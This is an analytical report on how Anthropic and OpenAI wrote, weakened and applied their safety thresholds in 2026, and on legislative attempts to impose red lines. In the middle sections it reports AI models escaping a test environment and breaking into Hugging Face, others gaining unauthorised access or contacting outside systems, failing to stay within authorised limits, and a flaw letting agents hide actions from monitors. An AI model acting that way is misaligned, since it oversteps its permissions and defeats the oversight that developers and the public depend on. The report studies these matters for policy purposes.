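Oliver Habryka thought Anthropic's promises about security had never been achievable. He recalled the company's staff telling him that it aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. When he said this was unachievable, nearly all of them dismissed his view, and he heard that Anthropic was on track. Karnofsky acknowledged that when he first promoted scaling policies, he too had doubted that companies could protect their model weights from states if very powerful AI arrived soon, but had hoped they would eventually "figure something out".

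A red line is meant for when safeguards are not ready. No company can guarantee that it will invent a safeguard, but it can always withhold a model until one exists. If it says it cannot wait, its reason is competition or cost, and the missing safeguard only determines how long the wait would be. Uncertainty about safeguards is therefore a strong reason not to promise a particular safeguard by a particular date, but a much weaker reason not to promise to withhold the model.

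Companies could also commit to measures short of a halt. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It could promise to keep any model above a certain threshold on those clusters until its wider security improved. That would limit sales but would not require new technology.

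### Benefits lost by waiting

Many dangerous capabilities are also useful. A model that can find flaws in software helps attackers break in, but it also helps the software's owners fix those flaws. According to Mathur, Amodei wrote in his November 2026 essay that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that this was representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Claude was also helping the company write its own replacements for software made by others.

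A ban on any use of models with strong cyber capabilities could have prevented much of this work and left the flaws for attackers to find. But the figure comes from Anthropic, and the number of issues is weak evidence of how many an attacker could have exploited.

Such benefits limit how long a release is worth delaying. Suppose a new medical model would prevent 100 deaths a month, but has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe that kills a million people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. Better safeguards that halved this chance would prevent 500 expected deaths, so it would be worth delaying the release for up to five months to build them. If the original chance were only 0.01 per cent, halving it would prevent 50 expected deaths, and a delay of more than about two weeks would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

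A company that waited until its safeguards were ready could therefore do harm. But the acceptable delay in the example varies tenfold depending on a probability that nobody can measure, and the company estimating it would profit from the release. The calculation also gives a catastrophe the same weight as an equal number of separate deaths. A society might reasonably give up more to avoid the catastrophe, because it might never recover.

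Karnofsky also wanted safeguards in general to reduce risk as much as possible "per unit of business pain". He was unsure whether Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks had been worth the effort, and he feared that burdensome measures with modest benefits would turn people against safety work.

A company can withhold a model from the public and still keep many of its defensive benefits by giving it to vetted defenders. Some people would still lose out, such as whoever maintains the computers at a small hospital, who may never get access and may need the help more than a bank does. This is a good reason to widen access as safeguards improve, but it is a weak objection to a firm promise to withhold general release until then.

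### The commercial explanation

Critics have a simpler explanation, that firm commitments cost too much money. Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026 and completed it the following month. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and about $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Before the listing, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion.

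Anthropic has also committed to spending heavily on computing power. Its agreements with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. At that rate, a quarter would cost $9.3 billion, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. By thezvi's estimate, Anthropic's total commitments for computing power are roughly $800 billion.

Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* noted the company's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of default. A company in that position would find it hard to promise to withhold its best model for as long as necessary.

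Anthropic could afford a short wait, though. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Most of its reported $80.7 billion loss was an accounting effect of its rising value, which increased what it owed on notes that convert into shares.

These figures establish a financial motive, but not that money decided the policy. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange about the company's record in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed conduct that suggested it was racing, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the February rewrite of the scaling policy. Amodei listed decisions that had been costly, including strict biological filters, the delay of Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He added that a sceptic could suggest an ulterior motive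 for each one.

He is right about that, so adding more examples to either list will not settle the question. It would be more useful to look at cases in which the two explanations predict different behaviour:

| Question | If the stated reasons matter most | If commercial pressure matters most |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company put in place of a faulty rule? | A better rule that can still delay a release | A rule that rarely can |
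| Does it make firm promises that cost little? | Yes, because the stated reasons hardly apply to them | Only if they will not affect a launch |
| When does it loosen its rules? | When it learns that a rule was mistaken | When a rule is about to become expensive |
| Does it accept a costly delay that no rule requires? | Sometimes | Rarely |

Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with one that applies only in narrow circumstances, and narrowed its security standard just before having to meet it. Williams and Freund thought the company could have made more firm promises at relatively low cost, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for its safety goals. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects but did not promise to keep them there.

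Other evidence counts against a purely commercial explanation. Karnofsky had begun arguing for the rewrite 20 months before Anthropic filed its prospectus. thezvi interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but about a month later the company delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

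These steps may have cost less than they seem to. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company's shares were up 8 per cent, at $99, after the announcement. One day's rise proves little, because share prices move for many reasons. But if investors welcome short delays, companies will have less reason to avoid promising them.

Internal records would be better evidence than any of this. They could show what the staff who assessed a model recommended, what executives decided, and whether anyone discussed the launch date when changing a rule. Without those records, the most plausible explanation combines the faults Karnofsky described with competition or cost. The faults were real, but they do not by themselves explain why Anthropic replaced the old promise with so little that could delay a release.

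### Other ways to write a promise

Companies can instead make firm promises about process, such as to run certain tests, publish the results and employ a minimum number of safety staff, whatever the tests find. These promises are achievable, and staff have less reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, because the finding does not trigger a pause.

Anthropic already makes several promises about process. It lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, gives the board quarterly updates on those reports, and commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it after releasing a dangerous model. Williams and Freund suggested requiring the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level. This would make the directors responsible for the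 decision, but they could still approve the release. Promises about process make it easier to check whether a company has kept to a red line, but they do not replace the red line.

Outside reviewers deal more directly with the pressure on staff, but Karnofsky had two practical objections to using them. If a reviewer reached an unreasonable conclusion, the company would struggle to reply in public without revealing secrets. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to those organisations.

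Anthropic's rules address part of this problem by barring reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. But when METR reviewed the company's private figures, it could only comment, and Anthropic still decided whether it had met the threshold.

If outsiders made that decision, the company would need a deadline and a way to appeal, perhaps to a second panel with the same access. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment within 30 days, and Amodei has said that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about a third of it if it waited 30 days while its rivals kept working. That loss would be substantial, but the deadline would limit it and the company could plan for it.

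The company could also make a firm promise for a fixed period, such as 12 months, and agree not to weaken it during that time. A badly chosen threshold would last a year at most, and the company would have to reconsider it when the promise expired. Karnofsky's rewrite took about a year without a deadline.

The promise's main weakness is that it gets easier to evade as its end approaches. If a dangerous model is ready in the second month, the company has to withhold it for ten months, but if it is ready in the eleventh, the company can release it after waiting a month. The company could prevent this by deciding on the next year's threshold six months early and keeping the old one in force until the new one takes effect. It could still break the promise during the year, because an end date doesn't enforce it.

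These approaches work better together. A company might publish the following:

> For the next 12 months, we will not offer general access to any model that an outside panel finds able to break into well-defended systems without human help. Vetted defenders may use such a model on our restricted computers. Six months from now, we will publish the threshold for the following year. The current threshold will remain in force until the new one begins.

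Under this promise, the company's staff would not decide whether a model had crossed the line, and there would be a plan for replacing a mistaken threshold. The company would not have to invent a new safeguard, because it could withhold general access while still letting defenders use the model. It might refuse to make the promise because a rival could take its customers or because it could not afford to wait, but it could not easily object to how the promise was written.

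## What have companies done when models reached their thresholds?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to make the decisions their policies were written for. When OpenAI rated a model at its highest level of cyber danger, it delayed some work, added safeguards, and released the model with its most dangerous functions restricted. It withheld a later model that had failed alignment tests. Anthropic restricted the release of one model and delayed the training of another, though its policy did not clearly require either.

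| Model (2026) | Threshold declared? | What the framework then required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Treated as High in cyber | Safeguards, though OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which ones | OpenAI released it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | No, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold | Nothing specific to cyber | Anthropic restricted its release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, July | Sol rated High, but outside experts thought both might be Critical | Safeguards at High, and at Critical a halt until OpenAI had specified stronger ones | OpenAI paused some research after the models broke into Hugging Face |
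| GPT-6 Astra, August and September | Critical in cyber | Adequate safeguards during development and before release | OpenAI delayed some work, then released it with restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Not the stated reason | Depends on whether OpenAI considered it Critical | OpenAI withheld it |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Critical in cyber | The same as for Astra | OpenAI gave it to vetted customers |
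| Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic had announced that it met its AI research threshold | No clear duty to delay | Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for tighter security, safeguards against misuse by customers, and protection against the model acting deceptively when staff use it on a large scale. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had left out the last of these.

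OpenAI argued in its defence that it needed the extra protection only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*).

That condition makes some sense, because a model that soon needs human help has fewer chances to do damage unnoticed. But in the same decision, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model's cyber capability as High without waiting for proof, and it did not take the same precaution with autonomy. If it had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it might have had to add the protection.

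OpenAI wrote the policy, interpreted it and assessed the model, so critics could object but could not settle the question. The dispute also concerned a protection for internal use, and customers would not notice its absence.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its cyber capabilities. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which had taken effect on 2 April, had no cyber threshold.

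The policy's other thresholds did not require the restriction either. Anthropic had been releasing models under its ASL-3 protections for almost a year. Its remaining promises of delay applied to models that could automate AI research, and it did not announce until November that it had met that threshold.

Anthropic therefore restricted the model on its own judgement. This is evidence against the view that companies hold back only when a rule requires it, and Amodei later listed the delay of Mythos among the decisions that had cost Anthropic money. But because Anthropic had made no promise about cyber capability, outsiders could not tell whether it had restricted the model enough, or what it would have to show before giving more people access. If OpenAI had built the same model, its framework would at least have required it to rate the model and decide on safeguards.

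### Had OpenAI's models already reached Critical?

Two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. The other was an internal research model of about the same scale, which OpenAI did not plan to release and which did most of the damage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

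Several outside experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical level. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the definition. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have the required safeguards before going further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models were at Critical under a plain reading of the policy. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if they were not, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

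OpenAI did not answer the question directly. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High rather than Critical. It did not name the research model.

OpenAI's definition of Critical includes exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. The breach is weak evidence of that ability because it involved few systems, and Johnson acknowledged that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. The experts had a better case under the part of the definition about new kinds of attack on hardened targets, since the models planned and carried out an attack that nobody had asked for. That case still depends on judging whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was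 new.

The experts gave good reasons to doubt that the models were below the Critical level, though they did not prove that the models had reached it. Less than two weeks after Nolan's article, similar doubt about Astra led OpenAI to announce that it could not rule out the Critical level and to pause some work. OpenAI has not publicly explained why it did not treat the research model the same way.

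The breach also reopened the February dispute. Nolan reported that the models had worked independently for days, which would seem to meet the condition about long-range autonomy. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in August that the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered riskiest.

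OpenAI later tested its customer safeguards against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. It already had these safeguards but was not using them on its own research model. This may have broken its promise to protect against misalignment during internal use, though OpenAI could argue that a test is not the "large-scale internal deployment" the promise covers. If so, the promise excluded one of the places where a dangerous model was most likely to do harm.

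California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests adequately. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law. He also called its safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he challenges, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

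OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the breach, and to its stronger safeguards. The allegations remain unproven. A court could find that OpenAI misled the public without deciding whether its models reached the Critical level.

### GPT-6 Astra

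GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a threshold affecting a company's work. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, it also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. It may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

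OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. Training and testing that met the new requirements could continue, and on 18 August a "significant number" of other tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The framework allows this because it requires development to halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced its stricter controls and the partial pause in the same statement, so the threshold may never have required a complete halt.

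On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI said the new requirements for the run were in place by then, so the order of events alone is not a breach. But the declaration came too late to force a decision about that run.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It acknowledged delaying parts of the model's development and release but did not give the original launch date, so the delay may have been shorter or longer than 27 days.

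The version of Astra for general use refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI first offered the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers, stricter rules for accounts it considered risky, and monitoring that could stop the model from acting without permission.

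OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security, long tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that users might have to review flagged actions before a task could continue.

OpenAI said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model, but it decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. The Critical rating led to a delay, more safeguards and restricted access, all of which the framework provides for, but the rating did not give anyone outside OpenAI the power to refuse the release.

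### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI went further on 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical model designed to find and exploit software flaws. CNA reported that the model went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for advanced, authorised security work such as testing whether attackers could break into a system. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks.

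OpenAI could reduce the risk from Astra by having the model refuse dangerous requests. That would make little sense for GPT-6 Cyber, because customers use it for many of the tasks that ordinary Astra users are not allowed to request. OpenAI must therefore rely mainly on controlling who uses it. Vetting can keep out most criminals, but it is less effective against a dishonest employee of an approved company or someone who steals an employee's login.

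The model had already been useful to defenders. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. It also helped them build working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. By the launch, Mozilla had begun releasing fixes, and OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the Linux maintainers.

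The same figures show why OpenAI restricted access. A malicious user with this model might find similar flaws and tell nobody. Even after a developer publishes a patch, many users take weeks to install it. Letting vetted defenders find the flaws first is reasonable, as long as they can fix them before attackers get similar tools. OpenAI's decision to widen access within weeks leaves little time to learn whether the vetting works.

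The release of GPT-6 Cyber also means that the public can no longer guess from a Critical rating alone whether OpenAI will hold a model back. In August, OpenAI stopped some work on a model because it might reach that level. Three months later, approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, which was rated Critical. The framework permits both responses because the decision depends on the quality of the safeguards.

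### The training pauses

OpenAI paused different parts of its work at least five times between July and September 2026. It has ended the broad pauses, though some smaller restrictions lasted longer.

| What OpenAI paused | Reason | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, from July | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI resumed them case by case under new controls |
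| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Hugging Face breach | Yes |
| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, from 7 August | Possible Critical capability | Partly, since some work resumed as it met the requirements |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Need for stronger security and evidence of alignment | Yes, on 28 August |
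| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Yes, on 1 October |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and it can involve giving the model tools and letting it take many actions without human review. OpenAI restarted the largest run while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Its expanded monitoring also required continuing use of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 per cent of the amount used by the model activity being monitored.

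The September pause followed a smaller incident in which a configuration error let a model in training contact an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI's monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if monitors found a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An unauthorised connection to the internet seems to qualify, so OpenAI appears to have missed its target by about two hours, though it may have classified the alert differently. OpenAI's new Control Room for shutting models down would help if the shutdown itself was slow in September, but not if staff took too long to decide.

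OpenAI used the pause to block internet access more thoroughly, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

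On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

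Anthropic also paused some training between July and September. It had disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests. In August, however, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. The pause did not stop Anthropic from releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, though some of the training could still have been on hold.

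Anthropic was still delaying its next training run in December, and Amodei said the company would wait past January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's release process

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected scientists' responses at the end of the month.

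This is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model over safety. The company cited the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, and capability thresholds do not measure such behaviour directly.

The framework may still have played a part in OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI treats good alignment as one of the necessary safeguards for a model at the Critical level. If Astra was as capable as its predecessor, which seems likely, a failed alignment test would mean it lacked adequate safeguards, and the framework would have required OpenAI to withhold it.

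In November, OpenAI described a release process that gives alignment a larger role. OpenAI reviews a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external release. If the evidence falls short of its standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

OpenAI trains its most advanced models without internet access because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once a model is deployed internally, staff can use it with access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk, so before that step it tests whether the model evades security restrictions and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. One method is to replay records of past programming work to see how the new model would act. Before external release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes the results,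 and has outsiders examine its most capable models.

OpenAI now monitors all use of its most advanced models during research and internal deployment, which fills a gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. The company also now has a way to stop a model that behaves badly but has crossed no new capability threshold.

However, the process is harder to check than a fixed limit. As 日本時事新聞 described it, the process has no published pass mark, so an outsider could not show that OpenAI had moved forward a model that had failed. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. OpenAI also promises to investigate every safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident. If staff disagree about disclosure, the advisory group decides.

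OpenAI had not yet made all of this a firm requirement. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was still developing a framework for these practices. OpenAI had also dissolved the team responsible for the Preparedness Framework in July, a change it described as streamlining, according to The Next Web. Losing the people who knew the existing rules best may make it harder to write better ones.

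### Incidents, judgement and thresholds

The companies usually made their biggest sacrifices for safety after an incident, a bad result in a behaviour test or an executive's judgement. OpenAI stopped large parts of its research after models escaped their test environments, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. Anthropic had no cyber threshold but still restricted Mythos Preview. By contrast, when OpenAI declared that Astra and GPT-6 Cyber had reached its Critical threshold, it released both with restrictions. Similarly, in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent and released them.

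This is to be expected from the frameworks, which call for a halt only when adequate safeguards are missing. An incident is also harder to dispute than a borderline test result, because it shows that a safeguard has already failed. OpenAI could not deny that its research model had broken into Hugging Face, though it could dispute whether the model met the definition of Critical.

The delay to Astra is the strongest counter-example. Astra was not involved in the breach, and OpenAI paused some work on it within hours of deciding that it might be Critical, so the threshold caused at least part of the pause. How much is hard to say, because OpenAI was already tightening its security after the breach and cited both the breach and Astra's possible Critical status as reasons for slowing down. Without the breach, OpenAI might have had fewer new controls to apply, and Astra might have met the existing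 ones sooner.

Anthropic's November delay doesn't fully fit the pattern either. Amodei said no incident had caused it, and it came roughly three weeks after Anthropic announced it had met its threshold for AI research. The threshold did not clearly require the delay, but reaching it may have made Anthropic's leaders more willing to wait. A threshold can influence a company this way even when the response written into its policy is weak.

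Thresholds may also have had effects that these cases do not show. Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 protections partly because its policy would eventually require them, and a company that prepares in time will rarely have to refuse a release. If safeguards are good enough when a model crosses a threshold, the policy has worked even though the company releases the model. Companies may also abandon dangerous models without telling anyone, in which case the public record would undercount refusals.

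The record is small and comes from two companies, whose decisions in 2026 were closely connected. OpenAI's pauses also put it at a disadvantage, at least by its own account. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* claimed that the September pause had "a real competitive cost". This weakens the suspicion that companies pause only when they have nothing to lose.

A company would find it harder to honour a threshold if a model had crossed it and was ready to launch without adequate safeguards, but had caused no incident. The company would have to give up revenue because of a danger that nobody had yet seen. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to this case, if OpenAI considered it Critical, but its bad behaviour in testing gave the company a more concrete reason to wait.

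## What did companies say when governments tried to make red lines law?

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed California's SB 1047, a bill to ban the release of dangerous AI models, and Anthropic withheld its support until legislators weakened the bill. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to publish their own safety policies, but neither law now bans the release of a dangerous model. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules.

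### Banning the release of dangerous models

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) prohibited developers from releasing such a model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyber attack on critical infrastructure. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

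The ban also covered internal use. A developer could train and test a dangerous model, but its staff could not use the model for other work, such as writing the company's software.

Under the ban, a developer would have broken the law by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if it had no red line of its own or had followed its own policy exactly. The bill set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk, so the company would have had to judge the risk first, and a court might have judged it later.

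New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused in certain ways. Like SB 1047, it counted internal use as deployment.

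The two bills differed over when the state could fine a developer. California could have done so only if a violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, though it could have asked a court for an order against the developer earlier. New York could have fined a developer for any violation.

SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the fine for later violations at 30 per cent. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as the fixed caps in New York's bill. For a model that cost $1 billion, California's caps would have been ten times New York's.

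New York dropped its ban. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) linked to the wishes of wealthy AI developers. She signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the amendments would lower the penalties, apply the main duties to companies with revenue of $500 million, and create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

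Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirmed that the amendments had removed the deployment ban. The final act is still stricter than California's current law in some ways. Companies must disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, versus 15 days in California, and the new office can write rules.

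### Requiring companies to follow their own policies

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a large developer to "implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 uses the same basic design. The framework must cover certain subjects, but the company chooses the thresholds and how to respond when they are crossed, so the state can enforce a red line only if the company has written one.

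The final RAISE Act similarly requires a company's framework to explain how the company reviews a model's risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy it or use it extensively internally, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The legislature's original version would have forbidden some of those decisions.

A company can also change its framework, and the final RAISE Act gives it 30 days to publish and justify a material change. It could apparently loosen a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 5 June that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish its reasons at the end of the month.

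Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised SB 53 for letting companies update their own policies. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, preferred RAISE's original ban because it would give the public some recourse against a company that failed to protect them. The group also wanted a federal agency to be able to set minimum safety measures.

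SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies it covers. Anthropic took in that much roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### Requiring companies to judge the risk first

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they comply. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter must set criteria for how much risk it will accept. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take appropriate measures, such as restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

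The company still chooses its own criteria, but its framework must say when it would stop, not just describe tests and reports. The European Commission can also challenge the company's judgement. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and, from August 2026, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $30 billion would be $900 million.

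OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way.

Meta had already promised in its own framework to stop development in some cases, and it could have signed only the code's safety chapter, as xAI did. Its refusal may mean that it was willing to follow such a rule only while nobody else could interpret it, but the evidence for this is weak because Meta objected to the code as a whole.

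The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for companies' published frameworks. An independent auditor would check each year whether a company was following its framework. A licensed outside organisation would also assess risk at the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

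The assessor would judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard resembles the one Anthropic adopted in February 2026 and has the same weakness, but an outsider would apply it.

### What Meta, Google and OpenAI said about SB 1047

Meta wrote to California's lawmakers and the governor's staff in June 2024. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He pointed out that no established benchmarks existed for the safety tests it required. He also argued that it would make developers liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent, which would discourage them from publishing their models, as *Big Tech and the little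 guy* (2024) reported.

Sherman was right that the tests were immature, and they still are. But eight months later Meta published its own thresholds and promised to act on them, so it evidently thought the science was good enough for a voluntary policy.

His objection about open models was stronger. Many startups build on models that larger companies publish, because they cannot afford to train their own. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* described critics' fear that companies such as Meta would stop publishing their models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it did not ban open models or cover startups.

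The final text supports part of each argument. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so publishing a model's weights was not automatically illegal. But the release ban also covered modified copies, including some whose safeguards other people had removed. A developer could therefore have published the weights of a fairly safe model, but would have found it very hard to justify publishing those of a dangerous one.

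Google claimed the bill would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI, Local News Matters reported. That is a prediction about where companies would do business, not an argument about whether a dangerous model should be sold.

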